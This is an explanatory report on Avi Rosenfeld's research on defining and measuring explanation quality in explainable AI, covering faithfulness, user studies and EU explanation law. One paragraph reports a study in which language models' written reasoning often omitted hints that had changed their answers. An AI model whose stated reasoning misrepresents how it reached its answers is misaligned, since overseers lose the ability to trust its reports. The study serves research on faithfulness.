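# Avi Rosenfeld on measuring the quality of explanations in explainable AI

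## Rosenfeld, Richardson and their definition of an explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Avi Rosenfeld, a computer scientist and professor at the Jerusalem College of Technology (JCT), studies how to tell a good explanation from a bad one and whether the difference can be quantified. He and his JCT colleague Ariella Richardson started with definitions in a 2019 paper, and in 2021 he proposed four measures of an explanation's quality.

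Rosenfeld came to the subject from other parts of computer science. A bibliographic database lists at least 63 of his papers from 2004 to 2024. The earliest deal with coordination in groups of robots. Later ones cover software that negotiates with people by chat, cruise control that learns a driver's habits, and predicting gastrointestinal cancer. JCT's *Faculty Research Profile* for 2017–2021 describes his general interest as using machine learning and data mining to build more accurate models, with medical data among the applications. Ariel Rosenfeld of Bar-Ilan University is a different person who publishes in neighboring areas, and the 2019 paper cites both men. The database lists a proposal for a test of machine superintelligence under Ariel's name, not Avi's.

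Avi Rosenfeld writes about safety in practical terms, asking whether a doctor or a rescue worker can trust a particular system, whether it is biased against some group, and whether a person can catch its mistakes before they hurt a patient. None of the titles in his bibliography concerns catastrophic risk from AI.

The definitions appeared in print more than once. Richardson and Rosenfeld published a survey of interpretability and explainability in the proceedings of XAI 2018, apparently the workshop held in Stockholm that July. The workshop's announcement, ILLC's *Workshop on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed "How should explanation quality be measured?" among its discussion questions. The full treatment is Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, an April 2019 preprint that the peer-reviewed journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*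 published in November. The journal version, *Explainability in human–agent systems*, has 194 citations in Scopus. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2020), *Why, Who, What, When and How about Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, is a short conference summary that repeats every definition except the one for justification and refers readers to the 2019 article as its extended version.

### The trouble with the terms

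By 2018 researchers broadly agreed that AI systems should be explainable, but not on what that meant. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, attributed the disagreement to the number of separate communities with a stake in the matter. Tim Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), used "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably for how well a person could understand a system's decisions, and kept "explanation" for the act of explaining a decision to someone. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, at Delft University of Technology, complained of the same confusion over four terms, including "understandability".

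Rosenfeld and Richardson attribute part of the confusion to differences between fields. AI researchers tend to speak of explainable systems, sometimes without considering machine learning at all, as in some work on automated planning. Machine learning researchers speak of interpretability, by which they mean that of the learned model. Rosenfeld and Richardson quote one of these researchers, Zachary Lipton, who complains that interpretability "has no formal technical meaning".

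Using "explainable" inconsistently is a problem for anyone who wants to measure explanations. If the word can refer to a model, to a chart drawn from the model, or to a reader's understanding of the chart, researchers can measure different things and report the results under the same name.

### Algorithm, interpretation, explanation

Rosenfeld and Richardson's 2019 definitions concern systems in which people work with an agent, meaning software that makes a prediction, recommendation or decision for or with a person. The definitions begin with the agent's training data, which consists of records. A record is one item, such as a row in a table, and a feature is one field within it. In their example, the features are age in years, height in centimeters and weight in kilograms, so one record might read 35, 160, 70. Every training record also has a target, the label the agent must learn to predict.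 Their example doesn't specify a target, so this report uses one discussed elsewhere in the paper, high or low risk of a heart attack.

The *algorithm* is the decision procedure that comes out of training on these records, whether a decision tree, a set of weights or a neural network. The *interpretation* is a function that takes the features, the records, the targets and the algorithm, and returns a representation of the algorithm's logic. The *explanation* is the understanding of the algorithm that a person gains from that representation. With words in place of the paper's symbols, the definition runs:

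$$\text{explanation} = \text{interpretation}\big(\text{algorithm}(\text{records} \times \text{features},\ \text{targets})\big)$$

Rosenfeld and Richardson use "interpretation" for the text or picture on the screen, which most people would call an explanation, and place the explanation itself in the user's mind. They present this as consistent with earlier work, which slightly overstates the agreement. One definition they quote in support, from Grégoire Montavon and colleagues, describes an explanation as "a collection of features" that contributed to a decision, and such a collection can be printed out, so it need not be in the user's mind.

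The formula also fits Rosenfeld and Richardson's own idea badly. They write that two users with different expertise will probably arrive at different explanations from the same interpretation. Read literally, though, the formula makes the explanation the output of the interpretation function and has no term for the user, so the explanation would be the same for everybody.

Suppose, for example, that the agent uses logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted features to get the logarithm of the odds, and that the interpretation is the list of weights, including 0.04 per kilogram of body weight. A statistician sees that ten extra kilograms multiply the odds of landing in the high-risk class by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5. A patient who has never met log-odds sees a very small number and concludes that body weight hardly matters. The patient has drawn a false explanation from the same interpretation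 that the statistician understood correctly.

Of the older theories that the paper reviews, the philosopher Peter Achinstein's is the closest to Rosenfeld and Richardson's definition. Roger Schank held that explanations deal with anomalies, events that do not fit a person's model of the world. Bas van Fraassen held that they answer a question of the form "why this and not that?". For Achinstein, an explanation is an act of communication, complete once the recipient has the knowledge she asked for. Rosenfeld and Richardson illustrate his view with a neural network that scores the similarity of two pictures. Few people could follow how it reaches the score, but showing the user the two pictures lets her check the result, and that can be enough of an explanation. It is hard to see how this example would meet their own definition, though, because the user confirms the answer without learning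 anything about the algorithm's logic.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers every outcome the algorithm can produce and draws on all the records and features. A local explanation covers a single outcome for a single record, such as why the agent put the 35-year-old who weighs 70 kilograms in the low-risk class. Someone can have a local explanation without a global one, and a patient usually wants only the local one.

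### Explicitness, faithfulness, justification, transparency

Four more terms describe how the three parts relate. *Explicitness* is how easily the intended user understands an interpretation. Rosenfeld and Richardson take the word from David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola, and concede that it is hard to quantify because it depends on the user. *Faithfulness*, which other researchers call fidelity, is how closely the interpretation's logic matches the agent's. It concerns only the interpretation and the algorithm, so in principle it could be assessed without a user.

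A *justification* is an argument that a decision is right, and it need not be faithful to how the agent made the decision. The statement "Most cardiologists would advise the same" might be true and might persuade a patient to accept a high-risk label, even if the agent based the label on body weight alone. Even a system with no interpretation to offer can therefore produce justifications.

*Transparency* requires both explicitness and faithfulness. In places Rosenfeld and Richardson also require the logic in the interpretation to be identical to the algorithm's, so a system that relies on a secondary tool to explain itself is interpretable but not transparent. By that standard, a decision tree fitted afterwards to imitate a neural network would fail even if it agreed with the network on every record, because the tree doesn't make the decisions. Transparency also depends on the user, because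 explicitness does. A short tree that splits on blood chemistry may be transparent to a physician but incomprehensible to the patient.

*Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (2020), a review of explainability by other researchers, describes the paper's contribution as a notation for defining explainability in relation to neighboring terms. That seems fair, since the definitions separate concepts that people had treated as the same but do not yet provide a way to grade any of them.

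### Six ways of producing an interpretation

Rosenfeld and Richardson sort the existing techniques into six groups and plot them on a diagram of explicitness against faithfulness. They positioned the groups using their own judgment and ran no experiment. They in effect treat the diagram as only a guideline, with arrows to show that a particular implementation may sit higher than its group. They also list how to measure both qualities among the open problems.

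In **transparent models**, the algorithm is its own interpretation. Rosenfeld had helped build a good example the year before. Sehgal, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning Creates a Simple Endoscopic Classification System that Improves Dysplasia Detection*, wanted to help inexperienced doctors recognize dysplasia, abnormal tissue that can precede cancer, in a condition of the gullet called Barrett's esophagus. Three specialists watched videos from 40 patients and recorded what they saw, and machine learning software turned their answers into a decision tree with two questions: whether there is a nodule or an ulcer and, if the surface is flat, whether its pattern looks abnormal. A yes to either question classifies the tissue as dysplastic. The results section gives the tree's accuracy as 92%, higher than any one specialist's, but the discussion section gives it as 96%.

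A person can memorize that algorithm, and the study gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Thirteen trainee specialists and nine medical students scored the videos, took a four-minute online lesson that ended with the tree, and scored them again. Their average accuracy rose from 60% to 66%, with most of the gain coming from the students, who improved from 53% to 63%. But everyone scored the same 40 videos both times, and the lesson also taught them to recognize the tissue patterns, so the gain cannot all be attributed to the tree.

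Rosenfeld and Richardson rate transparent models highest on both explicitness and faithfulness, provided the models stay small. A decision tree with thousands of rules is still just as faithful, but it is no longer explicit. A nearest-neighbor method, which classifies a record by finding the most similar known records, is explicit only if it uses one or very few neighbors.

**Feature selection.** A second approach cuts the inputs down to the few that matter, before or after training. Rosenfeld and Richardson prefer to do this with filters, which score each feature against the target directly from the data and keep the top scorers. The score can be, for instance, how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label. They cite a study by Alfredo Vellido and colleagues, who cut nearly 200 features to 3 before training a neural network to distinguish two kinds of brain tumor. A reader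 knows which three features the network uses, but not how it combines them. Rosenfeld and Richardson consider feature selection very explicit and faithful when combined with a transparent model, but potentially less faithful on its own.

Post-hoc model tools interpret a model after training has finished, using a separate method that tries to represent the whole algorithm. For example, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton used a trained neural network to train a decision tree. The tree predicted less well than the network, but a person could follow it. Rosenfeld and Richardson call such tools highly explicit, because a designer can shape them for any audience, but generally not very faithful, because the tree's logic may differ from the network's. They are not quite consistent, ranking transparent models as the most explicit in one passage and post-hoc model tools in another.

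**Post-hoc outcome tools** explain one prediction at a time, and the two best known are LIME and SHAP. LIME, by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of a record, runs the black box (a model whose logic a person cannot read directly) on each, and fits a simple model to the results to show which features mattered near that record. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to show that even text classifiers with high accuracy often relied on a document's heading instead of its content. SHAP, by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It treats features as players joining a team and credits each with its average contribution to the prediction over all possible joining orders. On the diagram, outcome tools share a position with model tools. The grouping is loose because LIME also selects features and charts them, and Rosenfeld and Richardson count its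 global variant, SP-LIME, as a model tool.

The standard example of visualization is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input, usually the pixels of an image, that most affect the score the model gives to a particular label. If a network labels a street scene "car", the map should highlight the car. Rosenfeld and Richardson place visualization low on both scales. Ordinary users find many of these pictures hard to read, and a highlighted region shows which part of the input mattered but not how the model used it. They also suggest that many visualizations amount to justification, which in their sense needs no link to the model's algorithm. That seems too harsh for saliency maps, which, as they note, generally come from the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input. They rate partial dependency plots, which chart how the average prediction changes as one feature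 varies, well above other visualizations.

The last approach, **prototypes**, shows the user other records. For the 35-year-old, it might show a few past patients of about the same age, height and weight, and what happened to them. Jacob Bien and Robert Tibshirani devised two methods for choosing a small set of records to represent a whole dataset. Rosenfeld and Richardson judge prototypes easier for ordinary users to understand than visualizations but no more faithful to the algorithm, since the examples do not describe its logic. They still think prototypes may be enough when the agent's performance is the main concern and the explanation is meant to win an ordinary user's trust.

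## When an explanation is needed, and one score for the whole system

Rosenfeld and Richardson argue that how to judge an explanation depends on why the system needs one, who will receive it and when. For example, an explanation that satisfies a regulator may be useless to the person whose loan the bank refused. Rosenfeld and Richardson think other researchers neglect the questions of why, who and when. Their table of the literature has about 70 entries for ways of producing an interpretation, compared with 13 for those three questions combined.

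### Why, for whom and when

They consider why an explanation is needed to be the most important question, and sort systems by whether an explanation is unhelpful, beneficial or critical. A robot that a person steers by remote control has nothing to explain, since it only carries out the operator's commands. They argue that an agent with full control needs no explanation either, particularly if its reasons are obvious, as when software recommends products by a well-established method.

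An explanation is critical when people cannot do the task, or will not accept the agent, without one. Tutoring software is the clearest case, because its explanations are the hints that guide the student. Explanations are also critical in search and rescue or medical diagnosis, where a person makes the final decision and has to judge whether to follow the agent's advice. An explanation is beneficial when the system would work just as well without one. This can also happen in medicine. If doctors already rely on a diagnostic black box because of its excellent record, an explanation won't improve its performance, but it may help researchers understand the disease.

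Legal duties fit this scale badly. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe an explanation that only shows compliance with the law as not critical, because the agent performs equally well without it. But a company that cannot lawfully run its agent without such an explanation would consider it critical. Failing a legal requirement can also bring the total to zero under Rosenfeld and Richardson's own score.

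When users need to trust a system, an explanation can be anything from beneficial to critical. They borrow a distinction from workplace research between knowledge-based trust, which depends on predicting what the other party will do, and identification-based trust, which takes longer and requires understanding what the other party wants. They conjecture that any interpretation may help build knowledge-based trust, but that only a transparent one can build identification-based trust. They are inconsistent about recommender systems, which they use as an example of agents that need no explanation but later include among the systems that should be transparent.

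The recipient of an explanation can be a regular user, an expert or an outside body such as a regulator. Regular users usually need something short, perhaps with a justification to reassure them, and too much detail may overload them. A scientist looking for new knowledge, or a lawyer checking compliance, may spend a long time studying in detail how the agent decides. Luca Viganò and Daniele Magazzeni, whom Rosenfeld and Richardson cite on security software, list the attacker among the possible readers. An explanation written for the system's designer could help an attacker break in.

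The agent can present its interpretation before, during or after the task. A user who must decide whether to accept a recommendation needs it beforehand. An interpretation given during the task can preserve trust when the agent makes a mistake, and one given afterwards can be used for reports and research. Timing also limits the choice of method. Post-hoc tools may be unfaithful, so they are a poor way to certify that an agent is fair before anyone uses it, but a transparent model can be checked directly.

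Their example of online stock purchases shows how much timing matters when measuring the quality of an explanation. A detailed explanation gives the buyer more confidence but takes longer to read, and by then the price may have moved. In a study that let buyers read at leisure, the detailed version might well score higher, even though it would cost them money in real trading.

### What European law requires

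Rosenfeld and Richardson give the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as one reason to explain decisions, but they misquote it. They write that users are entitled to a "meaningful explanation of the logic involved", but the phrase in Article 15(1)(h) is "meaningful information about the logic involved". As they use the term, an explanation exists only once the user has understood something, so a company could provide information without providing an explanation.

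The EU's highest court has since read the phrase in a way that brings it close to the misquotation, in its ruling of February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, says her credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her the information the GDPR requires, and the court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the EU court what the company had to do.

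The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

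In the 2019 paper's terms, "actually applied" requires faithfulness, and the requirement that the customer can understand requires explicitness. A justification would not satisfy the ruling. The ruling does not go as far as Rosenfeld and Richardson, who had suggested that only transparency may be enough when the motive is legal, and that black-box methods cannot provide it. A company can alter the data and rerun even a black-box model to find out how the result would have changed. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe a tool of this kind, which shows a patient at high risk of a heart attack what would have to change for the model to predict low risk, and they class it as post-hoc. The ruling also counts against their view that an agent with full control needs no explanation, because the GDPR right applies specifically to automated decisions.

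That text could still change. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that a proposal to amend the GDPR had yet to pass through the EU's legislative process.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, adds a separate right. A person can demand that the organization using an AI system give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, even if a human made the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

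Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026. The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed many rules on high-risk systems. The stated reasons were late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. But under the amended *Article 113*, the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, the delayed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. These start to apply to Annex III systems on December 2, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then, so it is unclear how far people can rely on the right before that date.

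### Multiplying the grades

Rosenfeld and Richardson propose grading the algorithm, the interpretation and the explanation, then combining the grades into a single number. In a system that recommends movies, the algorithm would be graded on the accuracy of its predictions, the interpretation on its explicitness, faithfulness and transparency, and the explanation on how the interpretation affects the user's behavior. Each part can have several goals, such as fairness for the algorithm and trust or scientific discovery for the explanation.

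Every goal gets a grade from 0 to 1 and an importance above 0. The importances must add up to 1, and the user, the designer or an outside body such as a government sets them. In the April 2019 preprint, the score for a system with $N$ goals is:

$$\text{utility} = \prod_{n=1}^{N} \text{importance}_n \times \text{grade}_n, \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{importance}_n = 1$$

Suppose an agent that screens loan applications has grades of 0.9 for accuracy, 0.8 for transparency and 0 for fairness, with importances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The score is

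$$(0.4 \times 0.9) \times (0.3 \times 0.8) \times (0.3 \times 0) = 0.$$

A weighted average would have given this agent 0.60 despite its complete failure on fairness. Rosenfeld and Richardson want the score to be zero, because they regard fairness as a hard constraint that a system must meet whatever its other merits. They advise designers to drop any goal the system does not need, since a zero on an irrelevant goal would also make the whole score zero.

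Some of the proposed goals overlap. Transparency already includes explicitness and faithfulness, so grading all three counts those two twice. The explanation's grade is also described as measuring the user's "acceptance" of the interpretation rather than her understanding, so a persuasive but unfaithful justification could earn a high grade.

### Why the importances have no effect

The formula has a more basic flaw, which shows up in a short calculation that does not come from the published literature. In a product, the order of multiplication makes no difference, so all the importances can go to the front:

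$$\text{utility} = \left(\prod_{n=1}^{N} \text{importance}_n\right) \times \left(\prod_{n=1}^{N} \text{grade}_n\right)$$

If two systems share the same goals and importances, the first bracket is the same for both, so their scores can differ only through the grades. Suppose system A has grades of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for transparency, and system B has 0.7 and 0.8. The grades multiply to 0.45 for A and 0.56 for B, so B scores higher whatever the importances are. Even a designer who cares nine times as much about accuracy as about transparency has to pick B, the less accurate system. Yet Rosenfeld and Richardson introduce the importances so that a designer can find the best trade-off between conflicting goals, and their example is the conflict between accuracy and transparency.

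Using the importances as exponents repairs the formula:

$$\text{utility} = \prod_{n=1}^{N} \text{grade}_n^{\,\text{importance}_n}$$

With importances of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for transparency, A scores $0.9^{0.9} \times 0.5^{0.1} \approx 0.85$ and B scores $0.7^{0.9} \times 0.8^{0.1} \approx 0.71$. B scores higher when the importances are equal, and A scores higher when the importance of accuracy is above about 0.65.

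| Importance of accuracy and transparency | Original formula: A | Original formula: B | With exponents: A | With exponents: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.113 | 0.140 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.050 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

A zero on a required goal still makes the whole score zero. The exponents also make systems with different numbers of goals comparable. Under the original formula, a perfect system with two equally important goals scores 0.25, and one with five scores about 0.0003. With exponents, a perfect system always scores 1. Rosenfeld and Richardson may have intended this version, since they use the term "weighted product", which is what decision analysts call it. But they don't mention exponents in their text, and they leave the formula out of their 2020 summary.

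Averaging also lets the weights matter, but it gives up the hard constraints, so a method can do very badly on a required property and still rank high. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, then averages the ratings, with weights for how strictly the AI Act demands each property. Sovrano and colleagues read Article 86 as requiring stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations. Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, has the lowest possible rating for stability but still comes second for Article 86, with 0.68 against 0.80 for SHAP. Multiplying each method's three category scores and taking the cube root, instead of averaging them, would put Anchors fifth. The ratings are matters of judgment, because the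 properties still lack general quantitative measures. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT draft them, then changed every one after reviewing the literature.

### Grades without a scale

The repaired formula still needs grades as input. The accuracy figures for A and B could come from an ordinary test, but the transparency figures of 0.5 and 0.8 are arbitrary, and in 2019 there was no agreed way to obtain real ones. For the user's side, Rosenfeld and Richardson suggest measuring performance and using established questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index, in which users rate how demanding a task was, and the System Usability Scale. These show whether a system is easy to work with, not whether the user understood its algorithm.

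They can offer only workarounds for grading the interpretation. An evaluator could grade each quality as present or absent, or give a grade above zero only to the best of the competing methods. Under their formula, the second option would give every other system an overall score of zero. Evaluators could also compare the interpretation with a standard dataset in which people have marked the words or image regions that justify each answer. But this rewards agreement with people rather than with the algorithm. If a text classifier relies on headings, a faithful interpretation will point to them and score lower if people marked other words.

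They also suggest counting a model's rules or features, on the assumption that larger models are less explicit. This requires no users, and Rosenfeld included such counts in his objective measures in 2021. But a count does not measure faithfulness, because a short list of rules can misdescribe a neural network as easily as a long one.

Rosenfeld and Richardson end with five open questions. The first is how to measure explicitness and faithfulness. They concede that "no accepted measures exist" for these qualities, and they do not know what the scale should be or on what basis to fit it between 0 and 1. The other four questions are whether black boxes can ever become as interpretable as transparent models, whether a justification is ever preferable to an interpretable model, what standard tasks could test interpretations and explanations, and on which tasks one kind of interpretation clearly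 beats the others.

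## Rosenfeld's case against relying on user studies

Two years later, Rosenfeld returned to the question of how to measure an explanation. In *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he argued that researchers rely too heavily on user studies, experiments that measure how people perform or feel when given an explanation. The six-page paper appeared in a conference track for "blue sky" ideas and contains no experiments of its own, so its case depends on its reasoning and the studies it cites.

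Rosenfeld starts with an invented company, XYZ, whose agent looks for cancer in medical scans. Radiologists find 97% of cancers, and the agent is 99.5% accurate. They miss different cancers, so a radiologist and the agent together could in principle find them all. But the agent gives no explanation, and XYZ has noticed that doctors often trust it when they shouldn't. The company wants to know whether explanations would help the doctors and how to pick the best one. It also wants to know whether the agent is safe, and how to quantify its bias if it misses cancers only in one ethnic minority.

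The doctors' task is hard. If the agent finds 99.5% of cancers, it misses 5 out of 1,000, and the radiologists miss a different 30. The agent is right about 30 of the 35 cancers they disagree on. A doctor who always defers to the agent finds 995. An explanation that helps her catch the other 5 still does harm overall if it also leads her to wrongly overrule the agent on more than 5 of the 30. XYZ could avoid the problem by following up every scan that either the agent or the radiologists flag. That would find all 1,000 cancers without any explanation, but it would also lead to false alarms, which Rosenfeld's figures don't include.

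### Yes-or-no and graded verdicts

Rosenfeld thinks a yes-or-no verdict is usually enough for legal, ethical and safety goals, and for scientific discovery. An unfaithful explanation fails because it describes logic other than the agent's. If XYZ shows a regulator a set of rules that ignore ethnicity, but the agent doesn't follow those rules, the regulator has learned nothing about whether the agent is biased. Similarly, a scientist gains little from a medical pattern that appears only in the explanation.

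However, XYZ could also check for bias without a faithful explanation, by counting how many cancers the agent misses in each ethnic group. The count would show unequal results but not their cause, and would be unreliable for groups with few patients.

Trust and joint performance need to be measured on a scale. Doctors may do somewhat better with one explanation than with another, and a designer may give up some transparency for a more accurate agent. Researchers usually measure such differences with user studies. Rosenfeld admits that this is tempting, but objects that users can be satisfied with a false explanation. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which four methods explain the same diabetes prediction by a neural network. SHAP counts the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients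 counts it as evidence for diabetes, and a patient could find either explanation convincing.

Users may also rate an explanation lower because it is accurate. Suppose XYZ's agent had learned to recognize a label that one hospital prints on its scans. A faithful explanation would highlight the label, and radiologists would probably rate it below an unfaithful one that highlighted the tumor. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) collect several versions of this objection. People who judge whether an explanation looks reasonable are partly judging the model, and they tend to favor simple explanations that match their expectations.

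This is stricter than the 2019 paper, which accepted unfaithful explanations for some purposes, such as winning an ordinary user's trust. By 2021, Rosenfeld doubted low-fidelity explanations even when the goal was trust or performance. He isn't fully consistent, since he also writes that post-hoc explanations help people understand black boxes. He would keep user studies but build them around his four objective measures.

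### Rudin's dilemma

Rosenfeld also borrows an argument from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) considers the most common kind of post-hoc explanation, a second model that imitates a black box. She argues that the second model misleads people if it follows different logic, and that they could use it instead of the black box if it follows the same logic. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten. Rosenfeld asks what a user study of such an explanation evaluates.

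Even an imitation that gets the predictions right can give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is software that predicts whether someone released from jail will be arrested again. Suppose it uses age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so an imitation could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately with a rule about race. A judge who read that rule would wrongly believe that the software uses race.

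The dilemma is weaker against explanations that don't try to imitate the whole model. "With €5,000 more income, you would have got the loan" can be exactly true of a black box, but it couldn't replace the black box. Accuracy can also be a reason to keep the black box. If the best transparent model found noticeably fewer cancers than XYZ's agent, using it would lead to more deaths. Rudin replies that the difference in accuracy is often negligible for structured data with meaningful features. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But XYZ's agent works on images, where she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains. She still argues that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

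The argument also applies to language models, though Rosenfeld did not apply it to them himself. Many of these models write out their reasoning before answering, and a reader may take the text for a record of how the model reached its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so the rates may differ for current ones. *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, includes a talk by Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI, who defines an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. In the 2019 paper's terms, that would be a justification. By Rosenfeld's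 yes-or-no standard, it could not show that a model is safe, however convincing users found it.

### What the cited studies found

Rosenfeld's largest piece of evidence is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, 3,800 online recruits estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw how much weight the model gave each feature, and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model also used either two features or eight, with the same or nearly the same predictions.

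Rosenfeld reports that "providing more detailed explanations hurt performance", which is partly right. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see that weight corrected the mistake less than those who couldn't. This happened in all four experiments except the third, in which people made their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, the effect disappeared for participants who were warned about the odd layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

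There is less support for his claim on ordinary apartments. People who saw all eight weights did worst in the first two experiments, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. Rosenfeld also cites the study as evidence that explanations can hurt users' understanding of the agent. That was true of the eight-feature model, but people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict.

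The study is also a problem for Rosenfeld because its explanations were completely faithful, since participants saw the model itself. The transparent model still made people worse at catching serious errors, and the researchers needed a user study to discover this. They conclude that designers should test on users instead of trusting intuition. One result does support his distrust of user satisfaction. In the first experiment, people said they were more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but they followed it no more closely.

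Rosenfeld misdescribes the research on saliency maps when he writes that the maps are often the same regardless of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some maps stay the same regardless of the model. They replaced the weights in trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, until no learned weights were left. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, kept producing almost the same maps. The maps from two others, the plain gradient and GradCAM, changed. The maps that barely changed looked like the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

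The actual finding supports Rosenfeld's case better than his version of it does. A map that stays the same after the model's weights are randomized can't be faithful to the model, however sensible its outlines look to a user. But the finding doesn't show that all saliency maps are unfaithful, and whether a method fails depends on the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed by highlighting that object.

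Rosenfeld uses "confirmation bias" to mean that researchers design studies to confirm that a poor explanation works. But the paper he cites, *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), discusses confirmation bias in doctors, who may settle on a wrong diagnosis and then look for evidence to support it. To counter this, Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that software show the patient's findings before its own diagnosis. They tested an intensive care tool with 14 clinicians, most of whom preferred not to see the prediction first. One clinician saw the system get the first patient right, started from its predictions for the second, and got that diagnosis wrong. He resembles XYZ's overtrusting doctors, but his mistake is not evidence that researchers bias their studies.

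Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) later provided better evidence of that in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, which examined 128 papers that tested explanations on people. In many of them, the researchers simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with something clearly worse, such as an explanation with grammatical errors. Thirteen of the papers did not report how many people took part.

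### The case for testing on people

Rosenfeld calls user studies the "gold standard", but most researchers don't test their explanations on people. Among 18,254 papers on explainable AI, Suh and colleagues found 128 that did, or 0.7%. They searched only titles and abstracts for human testing, so they probably missed many studies. Nauta and colleagues looked at 312 papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020. One in five included a test on users, and one in three offered only examples that looked convincing. Some researchers in Suh and colleagues' sample skipped user testing because their model was explainable by design. The apartment experiments suggest that this is not a good reason to skip it.

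Researchers who favor user studies can answer Rosenfeld by running better ones. Robert Hoffman and colleagues, whose 2018 paper on measurement he cites, distinguish between being satisfied with an explanation, understanding the system and relying on it appropriately. They also offer questionnaires and checklists. *What's meant by explainable model* (2023), a review, recommends either these or Rosenfeld's four measures as a starting point for a common standard. However, Stumpf and colleagues note that the trust questionnaire tends to include concepts other than trust.

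They recommend comparing how well users think they understand a system with how well they actually do. To measure reliance, researchers can have users answer first, see the agent's answer and then decide whether to switch. A good explanation would make users switch when the agent is right and keep their own answer when it is wrong. XYZ could run this test on its radiologists. Experiments on users' performance are no longer rare in absolute terms. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) gathers 68 user studies of saliency maps, nearly all of them experiments. Another review, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), lists the finding that explanations can make people trust a system too much even when the model or the explanation is poor. This finding supports Rosenfeld's worry, but it came from studying users.

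XYZ's agent misses one cancer in 200, so radiologists in a realistic study would hardly ever see it fail. Researchers can add failures, and the Dagstuhl report suggests a design for tumor images with 3 mistakes among 20 images. But radiologists might be more suspicious of an agent that is wrong 15% of the time than of the real one.

Stumpf and colleagues agree with Rosenfeld that researchers should check that an explanation is faithful before they show it to users. For audits of safety or fairness, they even consider performance and reliance irrelevant. But they still require the auditor to understand the system, and no measure of the explanation alone can establish that. Rosenfeld's own 2019 definition supports this requirement, because it places the explanation in the user's mind. In 2021, however, he treats transparency as a synonym for fidelity, which leaves out the user.

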